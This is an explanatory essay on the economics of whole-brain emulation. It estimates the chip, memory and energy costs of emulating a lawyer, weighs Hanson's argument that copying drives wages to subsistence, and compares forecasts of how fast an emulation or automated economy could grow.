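Memory has improved more slowly than processors. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory.

### Estimates since 2008

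In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human emulation would need between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail it must include. Their storage estimates ranged from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits, and the uncertainty has not been resolved.

The 2025 report works through two examples, neither of which can form lasting memories. One uses point neurons and simple synapses. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken over a few seconds.

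Synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic in the more detailed example. With 170 trillion synapses, 10,000 steps per second and about eight operations per synapse at each step, the total is

1.7 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

The report compares this with Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which can in theory do 10^20 operations per second. But that speed comes from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, which suit language models but are no use for scattered synapses. By the memo's estimate, an H100 can run brain models at 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips. Fetching every synapse's data at every step would need the memory bandwidth of about nine million chips.

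### How the memo gets down to 20,000 chips

Most of that work is unnecessary. The memo assumes that neurons fire about once a second on average, so nearly all synapses receive no spike at any given step. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the computer can wait until the next spike arrives to calculate its current value. This event-driven method needs about 100 operations per synapse per second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need regular updates and handling the spikes adds overhead, so the memo's estimate of the overall gain is 10 to 50 times.

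After that change, the number of chips depends mainly on how much data they must hold. The memo's estimate includes lasting changes in synapses, which roughly double the data per synapse, and saves some space by storing numbers less precisely. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the memo assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| | Weak synapses removed | Memory (petabytes) | H100s | Cost per hour |
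|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | Some | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Most | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The central figure therefore depends on deleting many of the lawyer's weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after that. The cost of learning is also very uncertain. If the data for learning must stay at full precision, the pessimistic case rises to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. If learning depends on much more of each synapse's chemistry than the memo allows for, the cost could be many times higher.

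Cheaper memory could lower the cost. Each LineShine node has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, and an emulation could perhaps keep its less active synapses there. The central case needs only about 5,000 chips for its arithmetic, so a machine designed for emulations could have far fewer processors for the same amount of memory.

### Faster than a person in theory, much slower in practice

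At N times human speed, the computer has 100/N microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine microseconds for spikes and communication. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. Adding chips would help only up to a point, because at 100 times human speed a step would last one microsecond, and a single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds.

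Actual simulations are much slower. The Fudan University simulation in Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, took 120 seconds of computing for each second of brain time when neurons fired 30 times a second on average, and 65 seconds when they fired seven times a second. It used time steps of a full millisecond, and its synapses didn't change with learning. Feng and colleagues also used fixed synapses. They report how much arithmetic their program did but not how its speed compared with a living brain's.

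If the lawyer's copy ran on 20,000 chips and was 65 times slower than a person, an hour of its thought would take nearly three days and cost $2.6 million. The memo's estimate depends on engineers doing much better. That is plausible because Lu's chips were older and had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, but nobody has demonstrated it.

These simulations also avoid having to store each synapse. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Fudan platform doesn't store information about individual synapses. Feng and colleagues developed a method that regenerates a neuron's connections from a formula whenever it fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works because the simulated connections are random and never change. An emulation of the lawyer would have to store the synapses, because they hold what the lawyer has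 learned.

### When an emulation could match a wage of $50 an hour

For the central estimate to fall from $40,000 to $50 an hour, costs have to drop 800-fold, which is 9.6 halvings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate the fall takes

ln(800) / ln(1.49) ≈ 17 years,

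or until about 2043. Epoch's margin of error, 36% to 66% a year, gives a range of 13 to 22 years. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics chips found that performance per dollar doubled only every 2.46 years, which would stretch the wait to about 24.

These rates are for arithmetic, but the memo's emulation needs memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied Nvidia's best chip from each year between 2007 and 2025 and found that memory per dollar grew by only 5.8% a year. At that pace, an 800-fold fall in cost would take about 119 years.

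That is probably too pessimistic, because buyers of top AI chips are paying largely for arithmetic. Still, the 17-year figure is reliable only if memory can get cheaper as quickly as arithmetic has. The table shows how other assumptions change the wait for an emulation that costs $50 per hour of thought.

| | Cost per hour of thought today | Years at 49% a year | Years at 5.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
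| Ten times as much data per synapse | $400,000 | 23 | 159 |
| No synapses removed | $80,000 | 19 | 131 |
| Central estimate | $40,000 | 17 | 119 |
| Five times human speed on the same chips | $8,000 | 13 | 90 |
| A compressed copy that needs 1% of the hardware | $400 | 5 | 37 |

### Simpler neurons and distillation

Simpler neurons would do little to reduce the number of chips, because synapses take up most of the memory. They would help more with speed. A point neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, while the memo's five-compartment neuron needs about 3,450. Using point neurons would eliminate almost all of the 11 microseconds spent updating neurons, and communication would then limit the speed. If communication took five microseconds per step, the emulation could run at 20 times human speed, and an hour of its thought would cost $2,000.

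More detailed neurons would raise the cost. The Allen Institute helped simulate a mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. According to Feng and colleagues, that run used 145,728 nodes, or one for about every 60 neurons. Each LineShine node handled more than four million simple neurons, though LineShine's nodes are also newer and faster.

Distillation could save much more. AI developers use it to train a small model to imitate a large one. Here, a small model would learn from the emulation to respond as the lawyer does, without tracking every synapse. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching the brain's abilities would take around 10^15 operations per second, hundreds of times less than the memo's central estimate for an emulation. If memory needs also fell by a factor of 1,000, the copy would run on 20 chips for $40 an hour, already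 cheaper than many human workers.

But Carlsmith's estimate is for a machine that can do what a brain does, and a distilled lawyer would also have to behave like a particular person. How well that would work depends on the training data. Engineers would have an enormous amount of data if they could train each part of the small model on the spikes in the matching brain region. With only the lawyer's words and actions, training would be far slower.

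The memo's author thinks distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years. To learn how the lawyer's beliefs and skills change over a year, engineers might have to run the full emulation for a year of its own experience, which would cost $350 million at $40,000 an hour. Hanson's economy could afford that, since a million copies could split the cost at $350 each. Many people would also object to making a copied person live through a year or more to produce training data.

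The small model might draft good contracts through different internal steps, as a partial copy trained on a job might. Hanson's predictions about the copies' psychology would then be less reliable.

### What Hanson's scenario loses if emulations start out expensive

Hanson's 1994 illustration assumed that a mind needs 10^15 bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. The memo's central and pessimistic figures are only 16 to 28 times larger. Such a mind would still need about 1,600 H100s and cost $3,100 an hour to run. Most of the difference from the memo comes from the hardware Hanson assumed. He imagined nanomechanical computers, with parts not much larger than molecules, that could run a mind about 260 times faster than a person on 16 watts. Billions of such minds could live and work in one high-rise building.

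Twenty thousand H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw about 14 megawatts. Even if the chips were free, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $1,400 an hour, so emulations can't become cheap workers until chips use far less power.

There would also be very few emulations. The memo uses a forecast of chip production to estimate that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will equal about 40 million H100s. That would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if it were used for nothing else. So few emulations could do valuable work in some specialised jobs but couldn't push down wages in general. Running at five times human speed or less, they also wouldn't see the outside world as nearly frozen, as Hanson's fastest minds would.

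The change might also be gradual, though Hanson expected a sharp transition once investors could profit from uploads. If costs fell year by year, emulations would first compete for the best-paid jobs. The cost of running one would fall from $200 an hour to $50 in about three and a half years at the faster rate of improvement, and in 25 years at the slower one.

Emulations would cost less to run if they arrived later, because hardware would have more time to get cheaper. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the first human emulation comes in the late 2040s. By 2048, the memo's $40,000 would have fallen to about $6 if computing per dollar grew 49% a year, or to about $11,600 if it grew 5.8%. At the faster rate, affordable hardware would be available when the scan was finished, and Hanson's assumption of cheap emulations would be reasonable. At the slower rate, the first copies would be scientific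 instruments or luxuries for decades.

### Competing with AI on the same chips

Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with people, but they would make AI cheaper too. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 copies.

The gap is wider for a single piece of work. An AI writes a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost between 3 and 9 cents. An emulated lawyer who spent three hours on the memo would use $120,000 of computer time, over a million times as much. The AI's cost could be higher, because a model may do a lot of reasoning before it writes, but even a thousand times as many tokens would cost no more than $90.

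Cheaper chips cut the cost of running an emulation and the cost of running an AI in the same proportion, so the shared hardware that Hanson counted on doesn't close this gap. It would narrow only if emulations needed less computing, or if AI needed more for the same work.

According to the memo, even distilled emulations probably wouldn't catch up. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with office work, and a faithful copy has to reproduce how a person thinks even where less computation would give the same answer. On these numbers, an employer would hire the lawyer's copy only for work that AI couldn't do at any reasonable price, or for a client who insisted on that lawyer.

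## How copying drives wages down

Hanson expects that where emulations can do a job more cheaply than both people and AI, pay for that job will fall until it barely covers an emulation's running costs. He made this argument in 1994 using the example of a contract lawyer who is already an emulation when someone offers to pay for a copy of her.

### The lawyer's decision

The lawyer doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If she agrees to be copied, she keeps her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy starts without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. For it to be worth living, the copy's wages and the income from any money it starts with must cover some minimum standard of living.

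The copy may need no money to start with. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still live acceptably. The lender could be the original lawyer, or an investor who takes a share of the copy's earnings.

The same calculation applies to every later copy. Each new lawyer lowers the going wage slightly, and copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one woman, but many lawyers who wanted higher wages have lost their work.

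Wages could fall this way even if most emulations refused to copy themselves for low pay. A human lawyer willing to work for half the usual rate can fill only one job, which barely affects other lawyers, but an emulated lawyer willing to do so could be copied into every legal job. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib, *The Age of Em* assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves into new job openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

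In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of hardware and utility costs by the time 1,000 people have become emulations that compete for jobs, assuming 1,000 useful "tweaks" to their minds. The number of people scanned matters because those willing to work for very low pay may be rare. If one capable person in 1,000 were willing, ten people scanned at random would include such a person about 1% of the time, and 1,000 people would do so 63% of the time. Investors would look for these people instead of choosing at random, so even a few dozen expensive scans might be enough.

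### The wage at which copying stops

Economists call this process free entry, which means that newcomers keep joining a market as long as it pays more than it costs them. Let P be the price of the hardware for one emulation, r the yearly interest rate, δ the fraction of the hardware's value lost each year, and e the yearly cost of energy and upkeep. The wage w then falls towards

w = P(r + δ) + e

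A subsistence wage is just enough to cover the cost of making and running a copy. If wages are higher, a lender can profit by financing another copy. If they are lower, a copy can't cover its costs, and nobody replaces its hardware when it wears out.

In this invented example, hardware costs $10,000 per emulation and loses 30% of its value each year, interest is 10% a year, and energy and upkeep cost $1,000 a year. The subsistence wage is therefore $10,000 × 0.4 + $1,000 = $5,000 a year. At first, 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and whenever the wage halves, clients want four times as many lawyers.

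| | Yearly wage | Lawyers employed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| The first emulated lawyer accepts no less than $20,000 | $20,000 | 25,000 | $500 million |
| A rival accepts $8,000 | $8,000 | 156,250 | $1.25 billion |
| Someone accepts bare subsistence | $5,000 | 400,000 | $2 billion |

The wage falls by 95% while total pay rises 20-fold. Total pay rises only if clients respond strongly enough to lower prices. If they wanted only 50% more lawyers each time the wage halved, total pay would fall. For the economy as a whole, Hanson (2012) argued in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that falling wages don't mean a poor society, because the number of workers grows much faster than the wage falls.

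The interest rate could easily be much higher than 10%. If lenders could double their money in a month by building factories, as Hanson's growth estimates suggest, they would want a similar return on emulations. Interest on $10,000 of hardware would then come to $120,000 a year, more than the human lawyers earn, and nobody would finance a copy. At $100 per emulation, the interest would be $1,200 a year. For wages to be very low in such a fast-growing economy, hardware would therefore have to be far cheaper than it would need to be at low interest rates.

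Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that talented people get today. Exceptional lawyers are expensive because they are scarce, but technicians could copy the best one as easily as any other. Employers would then use more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, since the two would cost about the same to run.

Caplan disagrees with much of the book, but at Econlib he reported near-complete agreement with Hanson that wages fall to subsistence when intelligent machines are cheap, near-perfect substitutes for workers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how wages crash if the supply of labour grows much faster than railways and other slow-to-build capital, because each extra worker then adds less. Emulation wages stop falling at w, where copying stops, but biological people would face the same competition and their wages could fall below the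 price of food.

### Values and subsistence

Two limits could stop wages from falling further. A values limit applies if no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The $20,000 and $8,000 rows show values limits. A subsistence limit applies if a lower standard of living would make emulations so much less productive that they couldn't earn enough to pay for it.

Emulations could still take some rest at subsistence wages. According to a passage of *The Age of Em* that Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work and rest restores about 1% per minute, so people need roughly a tenth of the working day for breaks. An emulation that gave up its breaks to save money would earn less.

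Hanson granted in 1994 that, with today's values, wages would stop at the first limit, because few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for subsistence. But he doubted that values would stay the same, because copying selects for people who accept less. In the example, a clan (all the copies of one original) that insists on $20,000 loses its work to one that accepts $8,000. The typical emulation soon has the values of the few most willing originals, even if nobody has changed their mind. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people who will value life even when it is hard, since such people are most likely to repay.

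Competing on wages takes speed as well as a willingness to accept low pay. Hanson measures these wages per contract drafted, so a lawyer who works twice as fast can charge less for each one than a slower rival and still live better.

Hanson expects selection to favour clans whose values lead them to earn the highest long-run return, whether they spend their money on copies, new skills or leisure. Simply liking to have many copies isn't enough. A clan that copies itself into jobs that don't cover their costs grows quickly at first, then runs out of money, while one that copies too little holds a shrinking share of total wealth. The winning clans would give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, but they wouldn't become as poor as possible. Hanson also expects them to have few children, because training another adult copy would almost always be a better investment than raising a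 child for decades.

Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it costs $10,000 to send a copy to try out a new line of business. One copy in ten earns $200,000, and the other nine run out of money and are evicted from their hardware. A clan that sends 100 copies spends $1 million and gets back $2 million on average, with only about a 2% chance of losing money overall. A clan that regards the 90 or so evictions as deaths doesn't send the copies, and falls behind. Hanson thinks members of the successful clans would see eviction more as people see a party they were too drunk to remember. They would still be cautious about risks that threatened all their copies at once.

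In Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that this selection undermines much of the rest of the book. If employers can copy anyone they like, he writes, they will choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", so Hanson can't use ordinary people's behavior to predict how copies will behave. The objection is strongest for predictions about leisure, love and politics, but it doesn't weaken the wage argument, because docile workers would make wages fall sooner.

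### Malthus and the human exception

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than total output, wages fall to near subsistence. Wages did stay near subsistence for most of history, but over the last few centuries incomes in industrial countries have risen far above it, and richer families have had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Caplan calls the Malthusian model "a colossal failure" for biological humans over this period, but thinks it would hold for minds that people can copy like software.

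Speed is only part of the reason copying would lower wages. A copy can start work at once, while a child takes about two decades to become a worker, but people could still outbreed today's economy if they wanted to. Hanson cites the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine survived and had nine children per family themselves, the population would grow 4.5-fold per generation. With 25-year generations, it would double every 11.5 years, while Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years.

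Human incomes have therefore stayed high in large part because of people's values about family size. Hanson regards the low birth rates of rich countries as a temporary result of recent rapid change, and expects people who want large families to eventually dominate the population. That would take centuries, partly because children often reject their parents' values. An emulation's copy, by contrast, starts with exactly the same values as the original, and an emulation that wants more copies can have thousands within a day if someone pays for the hardware. A preference for more copies could therefore come to dominate a profession of emulations within weeks.

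Emulations may care less about their copies than parents do about their children, though Hanson says this is hard to predict. The average preference hardly matters, because the few emulations that want copies can make enough to fill every vacancy.

### What could keep wages up

A government could limit the number of copies by requiring a permit for each one. In the example, a cap of 25,000 lawyers would keep the price of a year's legal work at $20,000, but the copies' pay would rise only if they held the permits themselves. If investors owned the permits, they could charge $15,000 a year for each one and leave the copy with $5,000.

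Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, and give the money to people who lose from the change. A tax of $1,000 a year per copy would raise the wage employers pay from $5,000 to $6,000, while the copies would still take home $5,000. Jobs would fall from 400,000 to about 278,000.

Hanson's main objection to caps on copying is that they have to apply everywhere. If one country forbids copying, another can allow it and take over the business. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he predicted that the few places that welcomed emulations early would soon dominate the world. So a cap could work, but probably only with a world government or a very strong treaty.

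Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued at length about minimum wages in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes wanted wage laws, collective bargaining and, if necessary, limits on reproduction. Hanson replied with the example of an emulation called John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware costs $1 a year per emulation, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, so obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him.

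To stop John, inspectors worldwide would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or work out how many people each product must have taken to make. Hanson therefore doubts that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He gives no calculation for this figure, which is best read as a guess about how much evasion governments could suppress.

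Hughes answered that people break speed limits and tax laws too, and that the usual remedy is better enforcement, which computers should make cheaper. He has a good case for the early years, because an emulation that needs 20,000 AI chips and 14 megawatts of power would be very hard to hide. But hiding one would get easier as hardware got cheaper, which is also when wages would be falling fastest.

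One of Hughes's proposals would legally require emulations to spend at least 30% of their processing time on unpaid personal enrichment. Compared with a copy that works all the time, a 30% requirement would raise the cost of each working hour by 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), far below Hanson's tenfold limit.

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about whether preventing copies does any harm. In the lawyer example, a minimum wage of $20,000 gives 25,000 copies a much higher income but prevents 375,000 others from existing. Hanson thinks that creating lives worth living is good, so he counts the missing copies as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes holds that only people who already exist have rights.

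**Cartels.** Clans could also agree to keep wages up. If all the lawyer clans in the example acted as one, their most profitable wage would be $10,000, twice the subsistence level. They would employ 100,000 copies and make $500 million a year above costs. If ten equal clans shared that profit, each would get $50 million. But one clan could offer its lawyers at $9,000, take the whole market and make $494 million. Each clan therefore has a strong reason to undercut the others, and outsiders have a reason to train as lawyers.

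A clan that is better than its rivals can keep some surplus without any agreement. *Boost For Being Best*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, estimates how much. If the best clan can take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and the second-best none, an agreement between them would let the best take 30 and the second-best 10. Competition from the third-best clan prevents them from taking more.

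Training costs are the most reliable reason for wages to stay above the cost of hardware. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a lawyer in a new specialty, and each copy then works for five years. Ignoring interest, training adds $20 a year to the cost of each copy if there are 10,000 of them, but $20,000 a year if clients need only ten. Pay would therefore stay much higher in small specialties than in occupations with many workers.

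If two clans both paid for the training, they might compete until neither recovered the money, and a second clan that foresaw this would not train. In the io9 interview, Hanson therefore expects the wage to cover each copy's share of the training cost, and also enough extra profit to make it worthwhile for a second productive emulation to compete.

Hanson expects clans to pay for their copies' training and recover the cost through contracts. Each copy agrees to hand over a fraction of its wages and to refuse any job that pays too little to cover that share. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objected that a copy facing deletion would gladly break the contract and work for less, and that one such defector, copied many times, could eliminate the clan's margin. Hanson replied that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt, leaving only those that had them.

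That explains why clans would want the contracts, but not whether they could enforce them. They might be able to, because a defector needs hardware and an employer, and courts could penalise anyone who supplied either. Where the law was weak, wages would be closer to bare hardware cost and clans would invest less in training.

A thousand copies of one novelist might write similar novels. Hanson accepted that this could put a large family of copies at a disadvantage in creative work, though he thought members of a million-copy family would try hard to be different. In contract law he expected large families to have an advantage, because clients could judge a new copy by the reputation of the others. Where clients pay for variety, the tenth copy of a novelist would add little, so copying would stop early. A novelist with no close rival could keep charging well above cost, as a popular author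 can today. This exception would protect unusual people, but less so as investors scanned more of them.

### Poverty without hunger

An emulation on a subsistence wage would be poor, because it would spend nearly all its income on staying in existence. But it wouldn't need food, and simulating a comfortable virtual home would take very little computing power compared with running its mind. Hanson says such workers need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime. Most also wouldn't have richer neighbours to envy, because most emulations would be equally poor.

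Emulations would work long hours, perhaps 12 in each day as they experience it. *Boost For Being Best* uses a ten-hour day and estimates that the best workers could afford two to six minutes of extra leisure per hour of work, or 20 minutes to an hour a day. This is in addition to the roughly six minutes of breaks per hour that keep them productive. Hanson treats this extra leisure as typical because he expects nearly all emulations to come from the best clans.

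Hanson's book allows wages of up to four times the cost of hardware and utilities, but in a reply to a 2016 review, Hanson guessed that wages were typically 10% above subsistence. The figures may differ partly because they include different things. If an emulation works 12 hours a day but its hardware runs for all 24, it has to earn twice the hourly hardware cost for each hour of work just to pay for the hardware.

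Caplan asks why the people who run emulations wouldn't make them feel pain and hunger so that they work harder. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. On that view, a comfortable life at subsistence pay depends on a copy being free to leave.

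Alexander worries more about workers who wouldn't want to leave. If employers can adjust emulated minds as well as select them, he expects something like a permanent, precisely targeted dose of stimulants that would stop workers' thoughts from drifting from the job. Such workers might report being perfectly happy. Alexander answers that the people in *Brave New World* are happy too, and that readers can reasonably reject a future whose inhabitants like it only because someone selected or altered them to like it.

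## How fast an economy of emulations would grow

Hanson expects that while wages stayed low, total output would double every month or so, compared with about every 15 years today. He has two separate arguments for fast growth. One uses a standard economic model in which factories can make workers, and the other extrapolates from the speed-ups that came with farming and industry.

### Why factory-made workers speed up growth

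Factories today can make machines faster than the population can grow, so there are soon too few people to use the extra machines. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500.

Economists often describe output with the formula

Y = A·K^α·E^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, K is the value of machines, buildings and other capital, and E is the number of workers, here emulations. A is the level of technology, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. If E is fixed and α is 1/3, doubling K raises output by only 26%.

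Now suppose a firm can build an emulation for p dollars, so that total wealth is W = K + pE. One more dollar of machines adds αY/K to yearly output. A dollar spent on emulations buys 1/p of one and adds (1−α)Y/(pE). Investors buy whichever adds more until the two are equal, which happens when K = αW and pE = (1−α)W. Putting these into the formula gives

Y = [A·α^α·(1−α)^(1−α)·p^−(1−α)]·W

The bracket doesn't depend on W, so doubling wealth now doubles output, and capital no longer has diminishing returns. If owners reinvest a share s of output and nothing wears out, the economy grows at the rate s·Y/W. Cheaper hardware (a lower p) makes the bracket larger and so raises the growth rate. With α = 1/3, cutting p to one-eighth makes the economy grow four times as fast.

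Suppose each human worker uses $150,000 of capital and produces $50,000 a year, which makes A about 941. Then suppose emulations replace the humans and owners reinvest half of output.

| Price of one emulation | Other capital per emulation | Yearly output per emulation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $34,700 | 6 years |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $16,100 | 15 months |
| $1,000 | $500 | $7,500 | 3.3 months |
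| $100 | $50 | $3,500 | 3 weeks |

On these assumptions the economy doubles every month once an emulation costs about $160.

The last row is hard to believe. An emulated lawyer might manage with $50 of equipment, but an emulated crane operator couldn't. In the formula, firms can always replace machines with more workers, so growth has no upper limit as p falls. If each unit of output requires some minimum amount of machinery, growth has a limit even when labour is free.

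### Machines that help workers until they replace them

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models how an economy might get to this point. He ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. As computers get cheaper, they take over the jobs where people's advantage is smallest. Each job is worth more when the others are done well, so at first computers make the work people still do more valuable, and wages rise with output. Once computers can do nearly every job, little human work is left for them to complement, and wages fall with the price of computers.

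Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* compares machines taking over jobs to a rising sea, which so far has covered one job at a time. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so once they became slightly cheaper than people, they would take over a wide range of jobs almost at once.

The simplest version of Hanson's model gives a growth rate of

g = (a + ℓn + mc) / (1 − k − m)

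Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), n is human population growth (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%, so they halve every two years). The other letters are weights for how much output depends on human labour (ℓ), computers (m) and other capital (k). Before machines replace people, Hanson sets ℓ at 0.25, m at 0.02 and k at 0.5. Growth is then 4.3% a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once machines replace people, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs and labour has a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

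Almost all of this speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If c were zero, growth after the transition would again be about 4.3%. Hanson deliberately chose weights that add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and fast growth depends on computers getting cheaper. If hardware improved by only 5.8% a year, as memory per dollar has in Nvidia's best chips, the doubling time would be more than six years.

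The result is also very sensitive to the weights. Raising them by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. In another version, technology improves with experience, and shifting less than 4% of human labour's weight to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A slightly larger shift makes growth accelerate without end. Hanson preferred the cautious version, which leaves out wear and assumes that new capital is ready for use immediately. It supports growth about ten times faster than today's, but its doubling time of 18 months is still much longer than one month.

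### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson bases the forecast of doublings in weeks on past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a series of steady growth rates to estimates of world output over two million years. He calls each period of steady growth a mode, and included the growth of animals' brains as an earlier one. The table gives his preferred fit, from the paper's 2000 revision.

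| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next mode were faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson explains the jumps by saying that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

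Hanson's preferred fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never doubled that fast. The figure is so short because the fit treats industry as a mode that was still taking over and would contribute more than half only from 2020. His other fit, which adds up four separate modes, gives today's economy the familiar doubling time of 15 years and the next economy one of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

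Hanson's forecasts of the economy's doubling time have varied widely. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. His machine intelligence paper cites a median forecast of one to two years, starting around 2025. The abstract of another version of the growth-modes paper has the doubling time "measured in days, not years", though there Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. IEEE Spectrum gives a week to a month, based on a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from today's 15 years, but a speed-up of that size would give three weeks to three months. By 2023 he was writing of doublings "every few months or faster", in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes.

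### How much the past can tell

Two jumps in human history, or three if brain growth is included, are very few to extrapolate from, and the oldest data is thin. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, and had to assume that output grew in line with population.

Hanson tested both fits by using them to predict, as if from 1900, how much world output would grow by 2000. The four-mode fit predicted 35-fold growth and the fit he prefers predicted 22-fold, while actual output grew 37-fold.

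Growth since 2000 is another test. In the preferred fit, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of farming's rate and industry's, and industry's weight rises from about 45% in 2000 to 50% in 2020. That implies growth of about 5% a year, which would have multiplied the economy by 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman (2020), the economy only doubled. The forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the 6.3-year figure, so this error counts against it.

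Roodman also shows that a smooth curve can describe much the same history without separate modes. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, roughly as output to the power 0.55, and the farming and industrial revolutions are small bumps on the curve. Extended forwards, the curve reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take that literally, but reads it as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, so output could shoot up, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. Growth could speed up enormously in both his model and Hanson's, but Roodman's gives no reason to expect the economy to settle at any particular doubling time.

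Recent evidence also casts doubt on steady exponential growth within a mode. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. Growth that depends on productivity would then slow as the economy got richer. This is a much bigger problem for the historical argument than for the model of factory-made workers, where output grows even if technology stands still.

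Liron Shapira objects in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that there is no clear rule for when a trend like this applies, and that causes are a better guide than past patterns. Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating the rates. That was a fair reply in 2023, but economists have since tried to estimate them from how factories, mines and power stations operate.

### How fast factories and power stations can copy themselves

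Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery takes steel. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the tables to calculate how quickly the economy could double if robots and computers did all the work and all output went into expanding the economy. He assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate the work.

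Even with free labour, the doubling time is between 6 and 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. The simple formula has no such limit on growth. In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and fuel, and construction delays, and gets a doubling time of 9 to 14 months for factories that run around the clock. If people consume a good part of the output, it rises to one to two years, which is close to the 18 months in Hanson's cautious model.

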